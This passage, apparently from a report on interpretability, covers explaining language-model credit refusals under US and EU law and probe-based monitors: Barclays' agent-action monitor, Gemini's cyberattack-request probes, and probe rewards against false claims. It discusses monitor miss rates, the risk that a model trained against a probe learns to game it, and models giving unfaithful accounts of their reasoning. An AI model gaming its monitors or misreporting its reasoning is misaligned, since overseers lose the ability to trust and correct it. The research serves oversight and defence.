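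Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant might not see how it relates to credit. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is acceptable on its own.

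The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a credit decision have the same duty to give those reasons as other lenders. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) records.

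The withdrawal removed a clear official statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving reasons, but it didn't change the act or Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complex models. The bureau could withdraw the circular without finding it wrong. It withdrew 67 documents together, and the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the bureau's position as being that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the compliance burden.

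### What EU law adds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A lender may still automate such decisions in some cases, for instance when this is necessary for a contract, but it must then let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The article may still apply even if an employee signs off every refusal. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score from an outside agency can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A language model's recommendation seems similar if staff almost always follow it.

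The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because the firm had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The firm might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

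The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops such a system or puts its name on it) to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for credit assessment to 2 December 2027. Article 86 also applies only to high-risk systems, so until then applicants who are refused credit will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

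### How bank supervisors treat language models

Supervisors care about both how a bank treats applicants and whether its models work. For 15 years, US banks validated their models under guidance known as SR 11-7, which three agencies replaced on 17 April 2026. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the new guidance covers whether a model's design is sound and how its predictions compare with what later happened. It sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

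A traditional scorecard therefore falls under the guidance, while a language model that makes the same decision does not. The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists what examiners may consider, including how serious and reversible a decision is, how independently the system acts, and whether the bank can explain or trace the system's outputs. Examiners may look more closely at real-time credit decisions. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

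A log would cover that last point but wouldn't show why the model wrote "refuse". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were already asking banks to map where they used AI in higher-risk areas such as lending.

### One refusal and its attributions

Suppose a woman applying for a loan earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,350 of it towards existing debts. She has been in her job for eight months and has never missed a payment. She writes that she needs the loan to move home after her divorce. The bank's language model gives "refuse" a probability of 80 per cent, and the bank wants to know which parts of the application led to this.

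It could remove statements from the application and run the model again. Say the probability of refusal is 20 per cent without the debts and the divorce, 60 per cent with only the debts, 30 per cent with only the divorce, and 80 per cent with both. The divorce then adds 10 percentage points if the debts are missing but 20 if they are there. SHAP, an attribution method that lenders often use for credit scores, averages over the orders in which one could add the facts:

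divorce: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

debts: (40 + 50) / 2 = 45 points

The two figures add up to the full rise of 60 points. They summarise how the model's output changes, but the bank couldn't yet give them as reasons in a letter.

The debts are the easier reason to give. "Debt payments too high for your income" is specific, and the test suggests that it's true. But the attribution only shows that the statement about the debts mattered, so the bank still has to check whether the model compared them with her income. The model might have reacted to the number of lenders on her bank statement instead. Changing her income while keeping the debts the same would help to distinguish the two.

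The divorce is a much bigger problem, because US law forbids lenders to treat applicants worse for their marital status. Leaving the divorce out of the letter wouldn't solve this, and the model shouldn't count it against her even if she would have been refused anyway, at 60 per cent. The bank should first find out whether the model reacted to the divorce itself or to the cost of moving, for instance by changing "after my divorce" to "for a new job". If it reacted to the divorce, the bank has to change the system, however good the rest of the explanation is.

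For an explanation in the style of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the bank would instead lower her debt payments in the model's input step by step until the model approved the loan. If that happened at $900 a month, the bank could tell her so. But a language model may not treat smaller debts consistently. It might approve her at $900 and refuse her at $850, so the bank would have to test a range of values before sending her that explanation.

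Asking the model for its reasons is easier but less reliable because, as with the planted hints, the model may leave out what influenced its answer. A model that counted the divorce against the applicant might write a letter that mentions only her debts. The letter would be wrong, even though it would look better than one based on the attributions.

### Letting a scorecard decide

A bank can avoid most of these difficulties by using the language model only to extract facts. The model reads the documents and fills in her income, debt payments, time in her job, savings and missed payments. A scorecard then gives points for each fact and adds them up. The scorecard has no field for the divorce, so the divorce is not scored.

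The commentary on Regulation B describes a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest below. If the pass mark is 160, the woman's result might look like this:

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
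|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments are 45% of income | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Eight months in current job | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Savings | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| No missed payments | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Total | 120 | 165 | 45 |

The letter would give her ratio of debt payments to income and her length of employment as the reasons. Both must be correct, because the points determine the decision. If the scorecard gives 60 points to anyone whose debt payments are below 30 per cent of income, the bank can also tell her, without running a model again, that she would have scored exactly 160 if her debt payments had been below $900 a month.

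The language model can still make mistakes. If it reads each of the five facts correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, about 10 per cent of applications will contain at least one wrong fact. But these errors are easy to find, because people can check a fact against a payslip, which they cannot do with the answer "refuse". The bank can require the model to mark where in the documents it found each number, have staff check 1,000 applications by hand, and show applicants the extracted facts so that they can correct them.

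This only works if the fields contain facts. If a bank added a field for "financial stability, from 1 to 5" and let the model fill it in, the letter could truthfully give "financial stability" as a reason. But the model might have lowered that score because of the divorce, and the bank would again be unable to tell.

The scorecard may also lose useful information. An applicant whose income dropped during an illness and has since recovered might do better with a reader who understands the explanation. The bank can measure how much accuracy the scorecard loses by comparing both systems on past loans. The readable pneumonia model was at least as accurate as its rivals, so the loss may be small, though loan applications contain more free text than those patient records. The bank could send unusual cases to a loan officer, who would have to give the reasons for the decision.

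### The Barclays experiments

Researchers in finance have also tried to make the language model itself easier to explain. An early paper, *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024), examined the attention patterns of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, when prompted to spot possible violations of fair-lending law. The most developed work comes from Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays.

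Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a flag for biased language in loan decisions. They made up a few biased sentences and looked for SAE features that were highly active on them. For any new text, they then calculated

bias ratio = active bias-related features / all active features

and flagged the text if the ratio was above a threshold. A remark that called a loan high-risk because the applicant was a single mother with an irregular income scored 0.41. A recommendation to approve someone with a stable job and a good credit score got 0.28. The three flagged sentences in their table all scored at least 0.36, and the two others scored no more than 0.28.

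Five sentences are far too few to test such a flag. The three flagged ones all mention gender, so a search for "mother", "female" and "male" would have picked them out just as well. The flag also detects biased wording rather than biased decisions. A model could give lower scores to everyone from certain neighbourhoods and generate a neutrally worded explanation for each refusal without ever triggering the flag.

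In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater raised a "credit risk" feature in Google's Gemma-2B while it rated statements about companies on a five-step scale. The model then rated 953 "very positive" statements correctly, up from 654. They suggest this could replace elaborate prompts, but don't report how the model does when simply prompted to judge from a lender's point of view.

Their second paper with the same main title is about agents. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor that reads a model's activations just before each step. In lending, it might warn that an agent is about to make a decision without fetching the applicant's credit report. They tested it on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The monitor averages the activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers, and SAEs turn them into features. From these, a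 probe calculates the probability that the next step needs a tool, using logistic regression like the final Alzheimer's model. A second probe rates the coming tool call as low, medium or high risk. Both learned from an NVIDIA collection of agent tasks. Tatsat and Shater also trained probes directly on the activations, without SAEs, and these were more accurate on new steps from the same collection:

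| Correct predictions | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, with SAE | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, without SAE | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, with SAE | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, without SAE | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The risk figures look better than they are, because most tool calls in the data are low-risk. Always guessing "low" would have been right 88.8 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7 per cent for Gemma, less than two percentage points below the SAE probes. The probes missed about three in ten high-risk calls.

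The risk labels came from a list of keywords for tools, such as "deleteaccount" and "sendemail". An agent can delete an account only through ordinary software, which could look up the requested tool in the same list and block the call before it ran. This check would match the labels every time, without access to the model's internals.

Missed tool calls are harder to catch this way, since the agent never requests anything. GPT-OSS missed about 34 per cent of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged roughly three quarters of these. In the main test, the probe also predicted a tool on 225 of 966 steps that didn't need one, so staff would get many false alarms. For a fixed process such as lending, a rule that blocks any decision until the credit report is on file would work better.

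Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because an SAE lets an auditor see which features led to a warning. This is a good reason in principle, but the feature labels often don't help much. For GPT-OSS, the top features for needing a tool include "coordinates, measurements", and one of the top features for risk is "motivation / overcoming challenges". Gemma's risk features, which mostly concern passwords and logins, make more sense. When the researchers removed the ten strongest tool features for GPT-OSS, the probe's prediction changed on four of ten steps. They point out that this shows what the probe relies on, not what makes the agent use a tool.

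The monitor also has trouble with unfamiliar tasks. In a share-trading example from another benchmark, it rated all five steps as high-risk, including two that only looked up an order or account information.

There is no public sign that Barclays uses any of this in its business. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, called the monitor a "research setup" in October, and neither paper reports a live deployment or explains a real lending decision. A working monitor might help a bank supervise an agent, but the bank could not give an applicant "feature 38,964 was active" as a reason for its decision.

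### When the bank can't see inside the model

Tatsat and Shater could read activations because both models have open weights. A bank that buys access to a closed model usually gets text back, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. It can't train an SAE on the model, run a probe or change a feature. It may not know when the vendor has changed the model. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a UK forum of financial regulators and firms, noted in its minutes that firms can have limited visibility over a model's design, performance changes and update schedule, and that vendors often make changes at short notice.

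The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains that, under the April guidance, a bank remains responsible for the risk of a model it buys from a vendor and should understand as far as possible how the model works. The guidance doesn't formally apply to language models, but the duty to give applicants reasons applies to both bought models and a bank's own.

The bank can still test the model from outside. To check whether marital status affects decisions, it could make two versions of each of 500 real applications, one listing the applicant as married and the other as divorced. Suppose the model refuses only the divorced version in 30 pairs and only the married version in 12. If marital status made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 tries. Since some models give different answers to the same prompt, the bank should also run identical applications twice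 to see how often the decision changes anyway. Similar pairs can test the effect of age, sex or a name that suggests a particular ethnic group.

Such tests reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to look for, which was also the problem with the shop's refund model. They are still good evidence about legally protected characteristics, because the bank has a list of those.

Comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers later did is harder. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records reflect its past decisions, much as the pneumonia records reflected who had received intensive care. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the pass mark and see how many repay. The bank would lose some money on bad loans, but it would learn whether the pass mark is too strict.

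The vendor could supply much of what is missing. Most basically, the bank could ask for a fixed version of the model, with notice before it changes, so that it can repeat its tests. The vendor could also calculate attributions or run probes on its own computers and return the results with each answer, without releasing the weights. The bank could check these results itself. For example, if the vendor's attribution indicated that the divorce had no influence, the bank could remove it from 100 applications and see whether the answers changed. For questions that outside tests can't settle, an independent auditor could examine the model's internals under a confidentiality agreement.

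In the EU, the bank may need this help to meet its own obligations. If it builds a credit assessment system on a general-purpose model, the bank will probably count as the system's provider and have to supply the documentation that Article 13 of the AI Act requires. The Act obliges the original provider to cooperate in some of these cases, but not if that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A bank should therefore read the vendor's terms of use before building the system.

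With a scorecard, the bank needs much less from the vendor. It can check the extracted facts against the applicants' documents, and after each update it can rerun the model on the 1,000 applications staff have already checked by hand. If the new version misreads more of them, the bank can keep the old one or switch to another vendor without changing the scorecard or its reasons.

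## Detecting harmful requests and false statements from model internals

The company that runs a closed model can read its activations for every request, while a bank that buys access to the model can't. The company wants to catch people who use the model to plan a crime or a cyberattack, and to know when an answer contains an invented fact. In the Barclays experiments, probes trained directly on activations were more accurate than probes that used an SAE. Google DeepMind made the same comparison on harmful requests, and the result helped change the direction of its interpretability team.

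### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the version for a whole prompt, which averages over the tokens:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one layer, n is the number of tokens, and w is the list of weights learned from labelled examples. The probe then adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p, using the same function as the final Alzheimer's model.

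Suppose each list has only three numbers, with w = (1, −0.5, 2) and b = −1. A prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1.5). The first scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and the second 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, so the average is 2.5. Adding b gives 1.5, and p is 0.82. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags the prompt.

The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already calculated to answer. Its weights separate harmful examples from harmless ones, but they explain very little, because the probe can work without anyone knowing which concepts the weights pick up.

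### Plain probes against SAE features

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model. A plain probe can use all the activations, so it can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE features, for concepts such as danger or violence, to be less likely to learn these differences and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

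They trained the probes on 4,046 requests, with harmful ones from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset, and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. The main test used 3,850 requests from other sources and in unfamiliar forms. Some of these looked harmful but weren't, for example because the user only wanted synonyms for words in an alarming text.

The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar requests and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, so it ranked almost every harmful request above every harmless one. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features separated them and did well on new requests of the familiar kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar kind. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

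Another experiment showed that the SAE loses relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The AUROC dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar requests, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the probe put about five more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. A developer who tested only on familiar requests would have thought the SAE's version was just as good.

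The SAE did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The plain probe would presumably have learned to treat questions as safe. The researchers evened out such differences in format before the final comparison, so the plain probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

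But other methods can find such errors too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets. They found faults in the data about as well without an SAE, for instance by reading the texts to which a plain probe gave its highest scores. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The same researchers write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team searched hard for a strong baseline.

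Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of their own result and negative results from other groups, and kept SAEs mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour and faulty data. They say that their own result alone would not have been enough to prompt this change.

Sam Marks, who has used SAEs to audit models, replied that the test doesn't measure how well an SAE breaks activations down into concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not yield a better probe, because a short list of clear concepts isn't necessarily the best way to classify requests. Smith and colleagues concede that they are now less sure of their original reasoning. But Neel Nanda, one of the co-authors, answered that a gap this large still suggests the SAE missed the right concepts. He would have been content with a result slightly worse than the plain probe's.

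Marks also argues that a probe used purely as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody uses what it has found inside the model. If he is right, the plain probe's success is a reason to doubt that this task needs interpretability at all, let alone SAEs. He expects more from tasks where nobody can collect the labelled examples that a probe requires. In one of his own experiments, a classifier had to guess people's jobs from short biographies without relying on gender, and SAE features let the researchers remove the influence of gender without any data that isolated it. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but he still thinks the method could help where there are no such obvious words to delete.

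### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind next had to make plain probes work in a product. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial models, for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because security staff and students ask legitimate questions that sound much like an attacker's. The usual alternative is to have another language model check every request, which could double the running cost if that model is as capable as the first. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as that second model.

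The simple averaging probe failed badly on long inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several large programs, and the long test prompts were close to that limit. In the worked example, adding 18 tokens with a score of 0 to the two in the prompt lowers the average from 2.5 to 0.25 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.32, which is below the threshold. Using the highest score instead of the average solves this, but then any one of a million harmless tokens can set off a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

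The probe that the researchers selected is a compromise. It takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

| Method | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
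| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The last three rows show language models that read the prompt and decide. The overall error covers nine kinds of test, short and long, and weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash and Pro have lower errors in the table than the best probes, despite the claim in parts of the paper that the best probes outperform all the language models. The margins of uncertainty are wide, so the paper's other description, "comparable performance", is safer.

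A probe trained on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.4 per cent, but training it took 22 times the resources. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts.

It makes sense to weight false alarms heavily because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million short requests are real attacks. Given its error rates, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 ordinary coding requests. Only one flag in 78 would be correct, so blocking every flagged request would be a mistake.

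Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. When about 8 per cent of requests went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a setting that cost a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash did slightly better than Flash, though here too the margins overlap.

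Google drew on these findings for the probes it has since deployed in the public versions of Gemini. The paper's main text doesn't specify which design Google deployed or how many real attacks it has caught. Every method tested missed some deliberately disguised requests, and the researchers present the probes as an addition to other safeguards.

Most of the improvement came from better ways to combine the scores of many tokens, and none of it required knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack. Google's AlphaEvolve, an automated system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions are kept, tried about 2,500 designs and found some that were about as good.

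### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

A false statement is harder to catch than a harmful request because its wording may look normal. A grader that searches the web can check each claim, but this becomes expensive when training requires thousands of answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history.

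Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with a web search. The researchers used the resulting labels to train two probes. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false. When that probability is high enough, the system prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.

Two further probes judge the outcome, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. They learned to imitate Gemini's verdicts on such attempts, and their scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning:

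reward = readability × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores the first two. If both scores are 0.9, a correction that the probe rates at 0.8 gets a reward of 0.65, and one that it rates at 0.1 gets 0.08. So a fluent correction gets little reward if the probe rates it as doubtful.

The trained model made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original. This figure applies to the whole system, which also generates 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and uses the probes to choose among them. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the trained model on its own would still make about 90. Resolving claims as the system catches them removes another 13, and putting the corrections into the answer while Gemma is still writing it removes 35, the largest share. Reading its own corrections apparently makes the model less likely to make further false claims. The model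 also makes slightly fewer claims overall, 59 per answer instead of 64.

The probes still miss many false claims. In one test they caught 56 per cent of them, and 85 per cent of the claims they flagged were false. Gemma corrected 22 per cent of the false claims the probes caught and properly withdrew 36 per cent. Overall, the system missed or failed to resolve 68 out of 100 false claims.

The method is cheap, however. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The $3,800 presumably excludes the cost of labelling the examples for the probes. They also tried another cheap method, asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose from 256 attempts, the probes' choices resolved the false claim nearly 15 percentage points more often than those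 based on Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about which corrections are right that its ratings leave out.

It's less clear how the whole system compares with other remedies. The main results don't include comparisons with a simple instruction to admit uncertainty or a search tool that Gemma could use while writing. The system achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent when it monitored the original Gemma, without further training, and inserted corrections. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the trained model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts, although the researchers checked many verdicts by hand.

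They report that Gemma's other abilities survived, but the evidence is weak. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 69.2 to 67.2. Its score on a set of mathematics problems barely changed, from 23.3 to 23.0, but Google's published score for the original model is 83.8. A setup in which the original model scores so low might not reveal any damage.

The more serious worry is that a model rewarded for satisfying a probe may learn to satisfy it without becoming more truthful, and the developer then loses a useful warning sign. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by having a frozen copy of the original Gemma process the text written by the model being trained, and running the reward probes on that copy. Training can change what the model writes, but not how the frozen copy processes it.

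The precaution seems to have worked here. Gemini's verdicts improved along with the probes' scores, and the reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations. But the training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the result. A developer could keep one probe out of training and occasionally compare its results with fresh web checks. If the probe's count of false claims fell but the web checks' count didn't, the probe would no longer be reliable.

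All the authors work at Goodfire, which also has a commercial interest in this result, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, covers the worry about detectors and the company's commercial growth. It also describes Goodfire's shift from SAEs towards the geometry of activations, so DeepMind isn't alone in expecting less from SAEs.

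### Steering a model with prompts or features

Developers can also steer a model by changing its activations to move its answers in a chosen direction. Such interventions can have large effects. For example, removing 500 neurons helped Llama compare decimals. But a developer needs to know whether a prompt would have had as large an effect.

*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares prompting and fine-tuning with methods that act on a model's internals. The model has to follow an instruction while including a given concept in its answer, for example by writing a recipe that involves bridges. One can ask for bridges in the prompt, fine-tune the model on suitable examples, or amplify the model's internal feature for bridges. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning often beat the internal methods on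 this benchmark.

The benchmark may have underestimated SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to fine-tuning with LoRA, the small add-on method, if developers use labelled examples to choose and label the features. That suggests the original test often used the wrong feature for a concept. But SAEs were attractive partly because they find concepts without labelled examples. A developer who has such examples can also use them to fine-tune, and so has little reason to switch to a method that is only nearly as good. Steering by a feature might still be worthwhile if it were cheaper, or harder for a later prompt to undo.

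### What interpretability research is for

Results like these have led researchers to argue about how to judge the field. Orgad and colleagues would judge it by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its findings about a model lead people to do something, outside interpretability, that they wouldn't otherwise have done. They also ask how precisely the work describes this action and how well it has been tested. The test should include ordinary baselines such as prompting, and should check that the change leaves the model's other abilities intact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion for general readers, suggests that instead of setting out to analyse attention patterns, a researcher could ask why a model invents facts when answering medical questions and use the answer to reduce them.

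Gemini's probes do well on precision and testing, but they explain little about the model. The question-mark feature is a better example of understanding that led to a decision, because the researchers saw what was wrong with their data and corrected it, though a method that needed fewer resources might have led them to the same decision.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI that can do most of what people can. They want researchers to measure progress on a task that can stand in for that problem today. They recommend first trying simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda contrasts this approach with his team's earlier ambition to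 reverse-engineer whole models.

David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the internals of neural networks, answered Nanda at a workshop in December 2025 with the story of Venetian glassmaking (*In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau 2025). Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful, so researchers should also follow their curiosity. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them.

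The history of probes supports Bau. As Kramár and colleagues note, probing began in 2016 as a way to find out what information the layers of a network contain, and ten years later it helps protect a commercial product. But this is one success picked in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other curiosity-driven projects led nowhere. Orgad and colleagues don't want to end exploratory work either. The two sides disagree about how long a method such as the SAE should keep receiving so much of the field's effort while simpler tools outperform it. The evidence on detecting harmful requests favours the pragmatists, but it has less bearing on questions for which no simple tool exists.

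Nick Jiang raises a more basic doubt in *On the practical applications of AI interpretability*, an essay that seems to date from 2024. He points out that people who want to know why a text model gave an answer can ask it, which makes other explanations less valuable. He adds that they may doubt the model's reply. Claude's false account of how it adds numbers is a good reason to do so.

The case for simply asking a model is stronger when the question is about a text rather than about the model itself. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a request is harmful works about as well as the best probes, and Flash, unlike a probe, could also give a reason that a human reviewer can check. The main argument for the probe is that it costs less. But asking Gemma to rate its own corrections gave worse results than reading its activations. A developer can test whether asking works well enough by trying it on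 a few hundred cases with known answers before building anything more complicated.

Jiang sees more need for interpretability in debugging and in models that don't produce text, such as those that generate images, forecast the weather or control a robot. Pleiades, the model of DNA in the blood, doesn't produce text either, so nobody could have learned by asking it that its Alzheimer's classifier relied on the length of the DNA fragments.
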